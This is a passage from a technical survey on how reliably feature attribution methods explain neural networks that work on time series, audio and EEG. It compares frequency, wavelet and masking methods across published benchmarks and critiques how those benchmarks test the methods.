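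LRP needs only one more backward step to move relevance from samples to frequencies, using the ordinary rule for linear layers. In the signal (1, 0, −1, 0), the one-cycle wave and its mirrored entry each contribute ½ to the first sample's value of 1. Each therefore receives 1 of that sample's relevance of 2. The third sample's relevance splits in the same way, so each entry receives a total of 2.

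For signals that change over time, the same technique works with a spectrogram, which applies the Fourier transform to one short window after another. Shorter windows show more precisely when something happened but blur neighbouring frequencies.

Vielhaben and colleagues measured this effect on artificial signals of 2,560 samples. They trained a small fully connected network to report which of four frequencies were present, then computed how much of the positive relevance fell on the correct ones:

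| Representation | LRP, integrated gradients, gradient times input | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier transform of the whole signal | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Windows of half the signal | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Windows of a quarter | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Windows of a tenth | 0.36 | 0.51 |

The three methods in the middle column got equal results because the network was almost linear, so the test can't rank them. The test also favours long windows, because the waves lasted for the whole signal and their timing carried no information.

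In a more practical example, a network sorted electrocardiograms into five types of heartbeat with 95.3% accuracy. For one normal beat, the time heatmap highlighted the sharp spike that a cardiologist would also examine. In the frequency explanation, much of the relevance was at frequency zero, the average of the signal. Frequency zero scored higher than any other frequency in 44.3% of the test samples. Vielhaben and colleagues conclude that the network had learned a shortcut. A time heatmap can't reveal this, because the average depends equally on every time point.

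The conclusion still depends on a reference value, as the explanation of a house price does. The score compares the average with zero. If no real recording has an average near zero, a high score may have little to do with what distinguishes one beat from another. A user could check this by shifting the recordings up or down and seeing whether the predictions change.

### Wavelets for sounds, images and volumes

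Wavelets are short waves that can be stretched and moved along the signal, so each coefficient describes a pattern of a certain size at a certain place. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues, 2025) uses them in the Wavelet Attribution Method (WAM), which places an inverse wavelet transform before the network and computes gradients with respect to the coefficients. One version follows the path of integrated gradients, and the other averages over noisy copies as SmoothGrad does.

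They tested WAM on 400 environmental sounds, 1,000 photographs and 298 scans of adrenal glands. The table shows the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better:

| Method | Sounds | Photographs | Scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.18 | 0.01 | −0.05 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.22 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.07 | 0.06 | −0.06 |
| WAM, path version | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
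| WAM, noise version | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.07 |

(The paper prints somewhat different values for three of these differences, but the best method in each column stays the same.)

Wavelets had a large advantage on photographs and a smaller one on scans. Ordinary integrated gradients did best on sounds. The path version of WAM had a much higher insertion score (0.44 against 0.27) but a much worse deletion score (0.26 against 0.05). A few wavelet coefficients were enough to restore the prediction, but removing them didn't destroy it, perhaps because other coefficients carried the same evidence.

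Waveforms seem to need new units more than photographs do, so the results for sound are somewhat surprising. They suggest that a representation can be easier to read without scoring better in a deletion test.

Wavelet scores can also show how much a network relies on coarse or fine patterns, which a pixel heatmap can't. Kasmi and colleagues added up the scores at each scale for 1,000 photographs and compared an ordinary ResNet with three versions trained to resist adversarial changes. The resistant networks relied more on coarse patterns and less on fine ones. Earlier researchers had found the same by filtering the images and testing the networks again.

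The user still has to choose the shape of the wavelet, and that choice affects which patterns stand out. WAM also needs a signal on a regular grid, so it doesn't apply to text or point clouds.

### Does a frequency have a true zero?

Some researchers favour frequencies because they seem to solve the problem of the baseline. In *Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution for Diverse Modalities and Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that you can delete a frequency by setting its power to zero, which removes one wave from the sum and leaves the others unchanged. They argue that a pixel can only be replaced with another colour, such as black or grey, and the network may react to that colour.

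The argument is correct about the sum, but the network receives samples or pixels, and removing one wave can change all of them. Removing the one-cycle wave from the click (1, 0, 0, 0) leaves (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0), which has a second click where the original was silent. Frehr, Pelayo and colleagues (2026) also note in *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* that setting frequencies to zero can introduce artifacts.

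A signal can be written as a sum of frequencies or as a sum of single samples. In both cases, setting one component to zero leaves the others unchanged, so this property is no reason to prefer frequencies either. In a photograph, the zero-frequency component is the average brightness, and setting it to zero means choosing a particular shade, which is the problem that Liu and colleagues wanted to avoid. Zero power is still a sensible baseline for many recordings, since real sounds often lack a given pitch.

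Their own method, Fast Fourier Correlation (FFC), takes a few steps of gradient descent on the input to lower the network's loss, then compares each frequency before and after. A frequency's score is 2p − r, where r is its original strength and p is the strength of the changed version measured along the original wave. Frequencies that the descent strengthened get a higher score, and those it weakened or shifted get a lower one.

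If a frequency doesn't change at all, p equals r and the score is r. FFC therefore starts from a ranking by strength and adjusts it. The results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, show how much the adjustment adds. The scores measure the gap between removing the most and the least important features first, and higher is better:

| How the features are ranked | What is removed | ResNet-18 | VGG16 |
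|---|---|---|---|
| FFC | Frequencies | 6.59 | 6.76 |
| Strength alone | Frequencies | 6.34 | 6.26 |
| Full-Grad, the best pixel method | Pixels | 2.87 | 3.00 |
| Integrated gradients | Pixels | 2.62 | 1.95 |

Ranking frequencies by strength doesn't use the network, yet it reached 96% of FFC's score on ResNet-18 and 93% on VGG16. Most of FFC's lead over the pixel methods therefore seems to come from removing frequencies instead of pixels. A few strong frequencies carry most of the energy in a typical photograph, so removing the weak ones hardly alters the image.

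The same fact may explain two other results. On ImageNet, removing the 90% of frequencies with the lowest scores left the networks about as confident as before. A vision transformer needed only 4% of the frequencies to classify 80% of the images correctly. These results may partly reflect a property of photographs, although Liu and colleagues interpret them as a discovery about how networks make decisions.

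### Which variable, and when?

Many time series contain several variables, such as a patient's temperature, pulse and blood pressure. An explanation then needs to show both which variable mattered and when. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) built 70 artificial datasets to test this. Each example was a grid of 50 variables at 50 time steps. In most datasets, they marked the class by raising or lowering the values in one block of cells. They varied the block's size and position, and the process that generated the background.

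The study trained four kinds of network: an LSTM (an older recurrent design), an LSTM with attention, a transformer, and a temporal convolutional network (TCN), whose filters slide along the time axis only. It tested ten attribution methods on each, including integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, occlusion and sampled Shapley values. The deletion test replaced cells with new values from the process that had generated the background, so the altered examples still resembled the training data.

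The attribution methods often found the right time steps but highlighted almost every variable at those steps. No method was consistently best, and the choice of network affected the results more than the choice of method. On the LSTM, removing the highest-scoring cells did not reduce accuracy clearly more than removing random ones.

The same methods did better when Ismail and colleagues treated the grid as an image and trained an ordinary convolutional network on it, and when they rearranged the grid into a single long series for a TCN. The failure therefore appears when a temporal network receives many variables at each step. Ismail and colleagues don't determine its exact cause, and they don't recommend treating time series as images, because that often makes the predictions worse.

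Their remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, scores times and variables separately:

1. It masks all variables at one time step, computes the attribution again, and adds up how much the scores changed. This gives the time step's relevance.
2. For time steps above a threshold, it masks one variable at a time and again adds up the changes. This gives the variable's relevance.
3. It multiplies the two numbers to get the score of each cell.

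The table shows the area under the precision–recall curve on a TCN, where 1 would mean that the method found every informative cell and no others:

| Method | Block in a fixed place | Moving block |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.331 | 0.225 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.294 | 0.241 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.344 | 0.288 |
| Plain gradient with rescaling | 0.399 | 0.335 |

Rescaling improved the gradient's scores by about a fifth for the fixed block and by half for the moving one, but they remained far from 1. Rescaling also requires at least a hundred more attributions for a 50×50 grid.

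The multiplication is also limited because the published pseudocode masks a variable across the whole series, which gives the variable the same relevance at every time step. If temperature matters only at step 3 and pulse only at step 7, the method gives temperature at step 7 and pulse at step 3 the same scores as the two cells that matter.

Later benchmarks used real data. *Time to Focus* (Mercier, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) compared 12 methods on six datasets with a one-dimensional version of AlexNet. An insertion test measured the share of data points the network needed to match 90% of its original predictions. On heartbeats, the network needed 6% of the points when they were ranked by removing one feature at a time, and 11% when they were ranked by integrated gradients. On hand gestures, it needed 26% and 12%, respectively. No method or family of methods was best overall.

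*On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification* (Balestra, Li and Müller, 2023) tested whether the points in a stretch of data kept the same ranking by attribution when the stretch was placed at three positions inside a larger window of noise. On records of electricity demand, the average rank correlation for integrated gradients was 0.85 with an LSTM, 0.06 with a TCN and 0.03 with a transformer. Like agreement across training runs, a high or low correlation here doesn't establish whether the attributions were faithful. In the earlier benchmark, attributions for the LSTM were hardly better than random.

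### Recent methods and doubts about their tests

Newer methods increasingly let the user choose the units. *Time series saliency maps* (Kechris, Dan and Atienza, 2025) extends integrated gradients to any smooth, reversible transform. For complex numbers, the method scores the real and imaginary parts separately and adds the results. It also allows new baselines, such as the same recording without one of its components.

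One test used a network that estimates heart rate from a light sensor on the wrist. When the estimate was accurate, the scores were concentrated at the frequency of the heartbeat and at twice that frequency. When it was wrong by 27 beats per minute, they were concentrated at frequencies unrelated to the heart, such as those caused by movement. Deleting the highest-scoring 3% of frequencies changed the estimate by 66 beats per minute on average, compared with 10 for the highest-scoring 3% of time points.

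Another example explains TimesFM, a general forecasting model, by splitting a series into a long-term trend and a repeating seasonal pattern. In a long-range forecast, the model underestimated the trend by 21% and the seasonal part by only about 5%. This tells a user which part of the forecast went wrong, though the example covers only one series. The method can also divide brain recordings into separate sources.

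The choice of units has large effects on benchmark scores. Kechris and colleagues measured how much the prediction changes as average values replace the highest-scored features. They compared their method with TIMING, a version of integrated gradients that scores time points. The cepstrum in the table is a nonlinear transform based on the logarithm of the spectrum:

| Dataset | TIMING (time points) | Fourier | Cepstrum |
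|---|---|---|---|
| PAM (physical activity) | 0.46 | 0.21 | 1.18 |
| Wafer (chip production) | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.24 |
| Boiler (machine faults) | 1.26 | 1.23 | 1.25 |

But replacing one entry of the cepstrum can change the whole signal, while replacing one time point changes only one value. The scores therefore depend on what was replaced as well as on how well each method ranked the entries or time points, as in the FFC experiment.

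Vielhaben and colleagues warned about such comparisons in 2023, because setting features to zero creates different artifacts in each representation. In their insertion test on spoken digits, the best representation depended on the attribution method. Integrated gradients improved from 0.34 on time points to 0.67 on a spectrogram, while LRP fell from 0.73 to 0.69.

Kechris and colleagues acknowledge that a badly chosen transform can produce a clean heatmap that misleads the user. They describe testing whether the units suit the question as an open problem.

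Frehr and colleagues' method, XACT, learns a mask over the coefficients of a spectrogram or a wavelet transform, so it is not tied to one transform. They train the mask to hide as much as possible without changing the prediction, and they penalize masks that are scattered or that highlight nearly silent regions.

The first test of XACT used artificial telephone tones, in which two known frequencies determine the key and up to four others are distractions. Of the two coefficients with the highest scores, 97% were correct for XACT, 93% for FreqRISE, which applies the random masks of RISE to frequencies, and 84% for LRP. All three methods used the same units and the correct answer was known, so the result is easier to interpret than a deletion test.

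On real recordings of speech and sleep, no method was best on every measure. On spectrograms of the sleep recordings, FreqRISE had the best insertion score (0.92, against 0.76 for LRP and 0.72 for XACT), but LRP was much less sensitive to added noise.

FreqRISE's high insertion score raised a further doubt. As the test added its top-ranked coefficients, the average probability of the correct class quickly reached 0.95, although the network classified only 80% of the recordings correctly. In the deletion test, the probability fell below the 20% expected from guessing. Frehr and colleagues conclude that these measures should be treated with care. An insertion test gives a high score to coefficients that raise the probability of the correct class, even when the network misclassifies the complete recording. FreqRISE has an advantage in this test because it also selects coefficients by keeping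 some and recording the class probability.

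## How well do attributions work on audio and speech?

Attribution methods work best on audio when the evidence occurs at a specific time, like a spoken word or a drum hit. When the evidence is spread across the whole recording, like a speaker's voice, even copies of the same network can get very different scores.

### Spoken digits

An early study, *AudioMNIST* (2018) by Becker and colleagues, applied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to networks trained on 30,000 recordings of spoken English digits. The networks classified the digit or the speaker's sex from either the waveform or a spectrogram. The LRP scores suggested which features each network had selected, and the researchers tested these suggestions by systematically altering the recordings. They also turned heatmaps into sound, and in a listening study the audible versions were easier to interpret than the pictures.

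Vielhaben and colleagues later used the same recordings to study frequency explanations. For a network that recognized digits, relevance was spread fairly evenly over time but concentrated in certain frequencies. If a network works this way, there may be no clear answer to which moments mattered most.

### Nine copies of one speech model

Many current speech models are transformers that learn from large amounts of unlabelled speech before being fine-tuned for a task. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether attributions are reliable for one such model, wav2vec2. Its convolutional layers turn the waveform into a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every 20 milliseconds. A transformer then processes the embeddings.

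For each task, the researchers fine-tuned nine copies of the model with different random seeds. They froze the convolutional layers, so every copy's transformer received the same embeddings. The first task was to recognize a speaker's gender and the second was to recognize the speaker's identity, both using 301 recordings of each of 40 speakers. The third was to identify the action, object and location in spoken commands such as "turn on the lights in the kitchen".

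| Task | Accuracy | Agreement on all recordings | Agreement where at least one copy was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 99.9% | 0.999 | 0.356 |
| Speaker | 99.0% | 0.983 | 0.677 |
| Action | 99.7% | 0.997 | 0.520 |
| Object | 99.9% | 0.999 | 0.602 |
| Location | 99.9% | 0.999 | 0.591 |

Agreement here means Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement. The nine copies gave almost identical answers, so Shen and colleagues assumed that the copies also used similar features. If so, a reliable attribution method should highlight similar parts of a recording for each copy.

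They tested the plain gradient, integrated gradients, LIME and feature ablation, a form of occlusion. Each method scored three types of input: the waveform, a spectrogram (with an inverse transform placed before the network) and the embeddings. The baseline was silence. A waveform has 16,000 samples per second, too many to remove one by one, so LIME and feature ablation silenced 10 milliseconds at a time.

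To compare two copies, Shen and colleagues took the 20% of features with the highest scores for each copy and computed the share that both had in common:

agreement = (number of features in both top fifths) / (number of features in one top fifth)

They averaged this over the recordings for each of the 36 possible pairs of copies.

Chance agreement is about 0.2. If a recording has 100 features, each copy highlights 20. If the second copy's 20 are random, they will include, on average, four of the first copy's 20, which is an agreement of 0.2. With very few features, rounding can change this. For example, if a command has seven words and each copy highlights one, chance agreement is 1/7, or about 0.14. Shen and colleagues therefore measured the chance level by shuffling the scores.

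When the methods scored every small piece separately, the median agreement was below 0.6 in nearly all conditions. Integrated gradients was generally the most reliable method, but its agreement didn't exceed 0.5 for most tasks. The highest agreement was about 0.7, for integrated gradients on the embeddings in the gender task, and it varied widely between pairs of copies. LIME was barely above chance in most cases. The choice of method generally mattered more than the type of input.

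Combining the scores over longer stretches, which could cancel out random errors, did not change the general pattern. Shen and colleagues summed the scores over 20-millisecond frames, and also averaged them over whole words so that long words had no advantage. Even on the command tasks, where whole words carry the meaning, agreement stayed below 0.6.

Agreement on the command tasks was much higher when LIME and occlusion silenced whole words instead of short pieces of audio, though it was lower for the location than for the action and the object. The type of input also made less difference with whole words. For gender and speaker, no combination of method and input was consistently reliable.

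Removing a whole word can work where averaging the scores of its pieces fails, because neighbouring pieces of speech carry much of the same information. Suppose "kitchen" lasts 400 milliseconds and the model can recognize it from any half of the word. Silencing one 10-millisecond piece changes almost nothing, so all 40 pieces score close to zero, and so does their average. Silencing the whole word removes all the evidence, and the output drops. Shen and colleagues similarly attribute the very small, noisy effects of single pieces to how closely related the pieces are.

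Dividing a recording into words also makes LIME's calculation easier. A three-second recording has 300 pieces of 10 milliseconds, and LIME must estimate a weight for each. For a seven-word command, LIME estimates only seven weights, and there are 128 combinations of words to keep or remove.

The high agreement on commands is partly due to their short length. In a command of about seven words, the top fifth may be a single word, so the measure mostly checks whether two copies depend on the same word. Shen and colleagues note that once a method can remove only the decisive words, there is little room for the copies to disagree. They conclude that standard methods work on speech when the task resembles a text task.

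### Do the copies disagree, or does the method fail?

Low agreement can come from a noisy method or from copies of the model that use different parts of a recording. Such differences are unlikely on the command tasks, where few words could determine the location, but much more plausible for gender and speaker. Pitch and tone of voice are present in nearly every word, so one copy could rely on the beginning of a recording and another on the end, and both could still classify it correctly. Near-perfect accuracy therefore can't rule this out. The low agreement on difficult recordings (0.356 for gender) is weak evidence for this explanation because it rests on very little data. The gender test set has about 2,400 recordings, and at 99.9% accuracy each copy misclassifies only two or three.

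Comparing methods on the same nine copies gives better evidence. If integrated gradients reaches an agreement of 0.7 and LIME stays near 0.2, differences between the copies can't explain the gap, so LIME's low agreement must come at least partly from LIME itself.

Agreement between the copies doesn't make integrated gradients faithful. Its scores depend partly on the difference between the input and the baseline, which is the same for all nine copies. Features with large values therefore tend to get large scores in every copy, whatever the copy has learned. The chance level of 0.2 doesn't account for this shared pattern, because shuffling the scores removes it. A comparison with copies whose transformers have random weights would show how much of the agreement comes from the input alone.

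Two further tests could separate the causes. The researcher could run LIME twice on the same copy with different random masks, so that any disagreement must come from the method. The researcher could also remove the parts that scored highest for copy A and measure the effect on copies A and B, similar to the deletion test that Jain and colleagues used on photographs. If A's output drops much more than B's, the copies probably rely on different parts.

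The cause of differences between copies hardly matters to some users. A linguist who wants to know which sounds reveal a speaker's identity can't draw a general conclusion from one copy if attributions for another copy highlight different sounds. An engineer who has to explain a decision by one copy needs an explanation that is faithful to that copy, even if no other copy shares it.

### When the position of the sound is known

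*Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues, 2025) reported a more favourable result a month later. It used tasks in which a model detects or counts events whose times are known, and tested whether the attribution scores were highest during those events.

| Task | Model | Recordings explained |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the word "little" | Classifier on wav2vec2 features, 82% accuracy | 50 |
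| Detect speech | Audio Spectrogram Transformer (AST) | 71 |
| Detect music | AST | 52 |
| Detect a dog | AST | 44 |
| Count the kick drums among ten drum hits | Recurrent network on wav2vec2 features, 97% accuracy | 50 |

They divided each recording into 100-millisecond segments and made 3,000 altered copies. In each copy, they replaced 20%, 30% or 40% of the segments with zeros or noise, in blocks of one, three or five segments. They then fitted a simpler model that predicted the output from the list of replaced segments.

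This simpler model was a linear regression similar to LIME, a version of SHAP, or a random forest. A random forest combines many decision trees, so it can represent cases where either of two segments is enough for a detection, whereas a linear model gives each segment a separate, fixed contribution.

The measure of success was the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen segment inside the event scores higher than a randomly chosen one outside it. A value of 1 means every segment inside the event scores higher than every segment outside it, and 0.5 is chance.

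All the methods scored well above chance, and all came close to 1 for the word "little". The random forest was best on every task, which suggests that interactions between segments matter. On drums, even the best method's scores didn't match the marked times perfectly. A drum hit is loud at the start and then fades, so the marked time includes near-silence that the model doesn't have to use. When Bolaños and colleagues counted only the first quarter of a second of each kick, the best method came very close to 1, and the order of the methods stayed the same.

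The two studies ask different questions, and the results are compatible:

| | Shen and colleagues | Bolaños and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they measured | Whether copies of a model get similar scores | Whether the scores match the time of an event |
| Tasks | Gender, speaker, commands | A word, everyday sounds, drums |
| What the methods removed | 10-millisecond pieces or whole words of the waveform | 100-millisecond segments in blocks of up to half a second |
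| Gradient methods | Yes | No |

Both studies found good results when a method removed fairly long pieces of audio and the task depended on particular words or events. The benchmark has no task like speaker recognition, where Shen and colleagues found the least agreement.

The measures also differ in how strict they are. Suppose a recording has 100 segments and the decisive word fills ten of them. Two copies both rank those ten segments first and order the other 90 at random. Each copy gets a perfect score in the benchmark. But agreement is measured on the top fifth, or 20 segments, which for each copy includes ten random ones. On average, about one of these random segments matches, so the agreement is only 11.1/20, or 0.56. In this example, perfect localization is compatible with an agreement of about 0.5, but not with one close to 0.2.

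Bolaños and colleagues also made their test easier by explaining only correct detections and, for speech, music and dogs, only the highest-scoring half of those. Excluding incorrect detections was reasonable because a model that detects a dog in the wrong place may be using something outside the marked time, in which case the marked time is no longer the right answer. But users often need an explanation most when a model is wrong, and the benchmark doesn't measure how well the methods work in those cases.

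Another experiment shows that the methods can reveal a fault in a model. Bolaños and colleagues added a cough at a random point to every "happy" recording in a collection of emotional speech. With the coughs, the model's score for detecting "happy" rose from 0.761 to 0.943, so it had apparently learned to use them. The random forest ranked the segments with the cough above the others, with an average score of 0.92. For one recording, the researchers also explained a model trained without added coughs. The attribution scores were highest at the word "great" and lower on the cough.

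A deletion test would have led to a different choice of method. On drums, SHAP was the best method when the researchers removed the highest-scored segments and measured the drop in output, but the worst at finding the kicks. They trust the comparison with known kick times more, because other work has shown that deletion tests can reward explanations that rely on uninformative variables. The random forest may also be at a disadvantage in deletion tests. Its importance values are never negative, so a segment that lowers the output can rank as high as one that raises it, and removing both may leave the output almost unchanged.

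### Explanations to listen to

Most people can't recognize a dog or a guitar from a highlighted area of a spectrogram. Several methods therefore return a sound that contains only the important parts of the recording.

Audio is difficult for attribution methods because sounds overlap. In a photograph, a dog in front of a tree hides part of the tree, so each pixel belongs to one object. As *Towards Musically Meaningful Explanations Using Source Separation* (2020) points out, sounds don't hide each other. When a singer and a guitar both add to the same point of a spectrogram, removing a rectangle around that point removes some of each. The parts of a single sound may also lie far apart in the spectrogram, because a sung note has energy at many frequencies.

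*audioLIME* (Haunschmid, Manilow and Widmer, 2020) uses a program that separates music into sources such as vocals, drums, bass and piano, instead of cutting up the spectrogram. It also divides the recording into time segments, so one feature might be "the drums in the second segment". LIME switches these features on and off, mixes those left on and runs the model on the result. The explanation is a mix of the features with the highest weights, and the user can listen to it.

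Haunschmid and colleagues tested audioLIME on two models that assign tags such as "rock" to music. One model uses 29 seconds of spectrogram and the other uses 3.69 seconds of waveform. They explained the models' tags for 100 songs, then gave each model only the highest-scored features and checked whether it chose the same tag. The models did so more often with audioLIME's features than with those from SLIME, an earlier version of LIME that removes rectangles from a spectrogram. audioLIME's features also did better than features chosen at random from those with positive weights. This is a demanding comparison because it excludes features with negative weights.

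In one example with the tag "female vocalist", the three highest-scored features were all segments of a woman's voice. That is reassuring, but the explanation can't show whether the model used the pitch, the tone or the words, because audioLIME keeps or removes each segment of the voice as a whole. Haunschmid and colleagues also acknowledge that the separation program can separate only a few kinds of source and can add artifacts. But fixed sources let a user count how often the drums or the vocals were important across many songs.

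**Listen to Interpret.** A street recording has no standard list of instruments. The method by Parekh, Parekh and colleagues (2022), in *Listen to Interpret*, instead learns a set of typical sound patterns from the training data. It uses non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a spectrogram X by a product:

X ≈ W · H

Each column of W is a pattern of frequencies, and the matching row of H gives the strength of that pattern at each moment. Since neither matrix has negative numbers, the patterns can only add up and never cancel.

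The method then works in three steps:

1. A small network reads the classifier's last three convolutional blocks and produces H. Its training has two main aims: W · H should reproduce the recording, and a linear layer on top of H should predict the classifier's output.
2. The relevance of a pattern is its overall strength in the recording times its weight for the chosen class, divided by the largest such product.
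3. The method keeps the patterns whose relevance is above a threshold and turns them back into sound. If the chosen patterns make up 3 of a total of 4 at some point of W · H, it keeps three quarters of the original sound there.

Parekh and colleagues tested the method on ESC-50, a collection of 2,000 environmental sounds in 50 classes. The main version predicted the same class as the classifier in 65.7% of cases. In the other third, the explanation comes from a network that predicted a different class, so it may not describe the classifier well.

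Removing the chosen patterns from a recording lowered the class probability by a median of 0.113 with a low relevance threshold and 0.002 with a high one. Removing equally many random patterns changed it by less than 0.0001, so the method does find patterns that matter to the classifier. But the classifier barely needed the few patterns with the highest relevance, probably because the rest of the recording contained enough evidence without them.

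Fifteen people also compared Listen to Interpret with SLIME on noisy recordings from New York. They rated how well each explanation matched the part of the recording that belonged to the class. They preferred Listen to Interpret for music, dogs and alarms, preferred SLIME for machinery impacts, and had no clear preference for the other classes. These ratings measure localization, and Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation can be easy to understand without being faithful.

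**Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers** (Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan, 2024) introduces a method that trains a decoder on the classifier's internal representations to produce a mask for the spectrogram. Training aims for a mask that keeps the classifier confident when only the selected part remains, and makes it lose confidence when only the rest remains. The selected part can then be turned back into sound. Paissan et al. tested the method by removing and keeping the selected parts, and by studying listeners' preferences. The removing and keeping tests resemble the training aim, which gives the method an advantage over methods without such training, as it did for AudioGenX.

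A user can hear the evidence for a prediction without knowing which property of it the classifier detected. *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (Das and Hitzler, 2026) addresses this by describing single units inside a network with words such as "soft" and "melodic". But these descriptions apply to the units in general and don't explain a particular prediction.

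### What replaces the missing sound?

A classifier of everyday sounds may have classes for silence, hum and noise, so it may detect the sound used to replace part of a recording, even if that is silence. García-Peguinho, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition*, replaced entire recordings with three kinds of fill and recorded what the classifiers detected. They tested AST and two versions of a network called PANNs on 1,100 clips. One version of PANNs had been trained with SpecAugment, which sets strips of the spectrogram to zero.

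| Fill | AST | PANNs without SpecAugment | PANNs with SpecAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | Silence (0.61) | Silence (0.33) | Music (0.19) |
| Average strength of each frequency | Mains hum (0.69) | Buzzer (0.22) | Sine wave (0.51) |
| Noise | White noise (0.47) | White noise (0.34) | Static (0.23) |

The table shows the most common top class and the average confidence in it. None of the fills is neutral, and different networks can classify the same fill as different sounds. The average and noise fills also depend on the clip they replace, so they keep some information about it even when the whole clip is masked.

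García-Peguinho and colleagues then replaced only part of each clip, using 9,600 masks per clip. AST and PANNs score 527 classes, so each output is a point in a 527-dimensional space. If a mask only removed evidence, one might expect that point to lie on the straight line between the outputs for the fully masked clip and the original. The researchers measured its distance from that line.

Suppose there are two classes, "dog" and "hum". The fully masked clip scores 0 for both, the original scores 4 for "dog" and 0 for "hum", and a half-masked clip scores 2 for both. Relative to the fully masked clip, the half-masked clip's output has moved 2 along the line towards the original's output and 2 sideways. The total distance is √8, or about 2.83, so the sideways share is 2/2.83, or about 71%. A method that follows only the "dog" score would record the increase of 2 in that score but miss the equal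 increase in "hum".

The average sideways share was 41% to 53% for AST and 67% to 77% for the two versions of PANNs. The sideways share and the share along the line don't add up to 100%. In the example, both are 71% of the total distance. A sideways share of 41% goes with about 91% along the line, and 77% goes with about 64%.

The fill doesn't cause all of the sideways movement either. If a clip contains a dog and rain, and a mask removes mostly the dog, the output should move toward "rain" even if the removal were perfect. The percentages therefore don't measure how wrong an attribution is. The scores of the correct class are more direct evidence of a problem. On AST, keeping only 2.5% of a clip and filling the rest with noise moved this score about 52% of the way from its value for the fully masked clip to its value for the original. If the effects of the clip's parts simply added up, 2.5%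 would be expected on average.

The same fill can distort attributions more for one combination of method and network than for another, partly because methods weight masks differently. LIME gives more weight to nearly complete clips, where AST's sideways movement was smallest. SHAP gives less weight to clips with about half missing, where the sideways movement of PANNs was largest. RISE weights all masks equally.

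Training with SpecAugment made PANNs more stable when zeros replaced part of the sound, but made little difference for the other two fills. A user who knows how a network was trained can choose a fill that was used in its training. Exposure to a fill during training might also explain why Bolaños and colleagues found that zeros worked better than noise on all three AST tasks but not on drums. They suspect that the best fill depends on the model.

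### Frequency bands in machine sounds

Factories use sound to detect faults in machines. The model usually learns only from recordings of machines working normally, then computes how much a new recording differs from them. *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI* (Buck, Cosma and colleagues, 2026) tested four attribution methods on such a model, using 200 test recordings for each of 14 types of machine.

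They divided the spectrogram into five bands of 1,600 Hz and computed the average relevance of each band. Then they set one band at a time to zero, measured the change in the model's output, and computed the rank correlation between relevance and change:

| Method | Overall correlation | Lowest for a machine | Highest for a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.884 | 0.529 (toy drone) | 0.976 (fan) |
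| Grad-CAM | 0.536 | −0.253 (toy train) | 0.922 (toy car) |
| Integrated gradients | 0.530 | 0.353 (valve) | 0.949 (grinder) |
| SmoothGrad | 0.400 | 0.090 (band saw) | 0.751 (valve) |

Occlusion performed best on nine of the 14 machines. Buck and colleagues acknowledge that the test favours it, because occlusion also removes parts of the spectrogram and measures the change. Its high correlation mainly shows that the effects of removing small patches predict the effect of removing a whole band. The differences among the other three methods are more informative. Grad-CAM's results varied so much that a user would have to test it on each type of machine.

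The test did not compare the four attribution methods with a ranking of frequencies by strength. All four highlighted low and middle frequencies, which usually contain the most energy in these recordings. On photographs, ranking frequencies by strength alone came close to the best attribution method, and it might do well here too. Without that comparison, a correlation of 0.53 is weak evidence that integrated gradients has found anything specific to the model.

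Some of the statistics also call for caution. For integrated gradients, one correlation of 0.595 has a p-value of 0.861, while a much weaker correlation of 0.090 for SmoothGrad has a p-value below 0.001. The paper is also unclear about whether the model was retrained after each band was removed. One passage says it was, which would mean that a different model was tested, but another describes only a change to the test recording.

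In a separate experiment that did use retraining, removing the lowest frequency band lowered the detection score on the first group of machines from 73.5% to 63.0%, and removing the highest band raised it to 76.8%. On the second group, removing any band lowered the score from 72%, and removing the band between 4,800 and 6,400 Hz lowered it most.

Buck and colleagues suggest that a reliable attribution method should give little relevance to a frequency band if removing it improves detection. That would be a mistake if the original model relied on the band. For example, high frequencies may contain noise that misleads the model. A faithful attribution should then give them a high score, because an engineer needs to know about the noise to fix the model.

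## How well do attributions work on EEG?

Several attribution methods can find signals that researchers plant in simulated EEG, but their scores on real recordings are hard to check and easy to misread. Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages at many points on the scalp, often hundreds of times per second. Neural networks use these recordings to detect epileptic seizures, identify sleep stages or let people control a device. An attribution method gives each electrode a score at each moment. Researchers often average these scores over time and plot them on an outline of the head to make a scalp map.

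The activity of one brain area spreads through the skull and skin to nearly every electrode, so each electrode records a mixture of many sources. Eye movements, muscles and electrical equipment add noise that can be far stronger than the brain signal. The useful evidence may be a brief response at a certain moment, a rhythm in a certain frequency band, or a difference between the left and right sides of the head. Even an expert often can't mark where this evidence is in a single EEG recording, the way anyone can draw a box around a dog in a photograph.

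A network may also learn from noise in the EEG. *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG* (Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal, 2023) cites reviews in which more than 60% of deep learning studies did nothing to remove this noise.

### A channel that only cancels noise

Suppose the first of two electrodes records a brain signal s plus some noise d, and the second records only the noise. A model can recover the signal by subtraction:

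f = x₁ − x₂ = (s + d) − d = s

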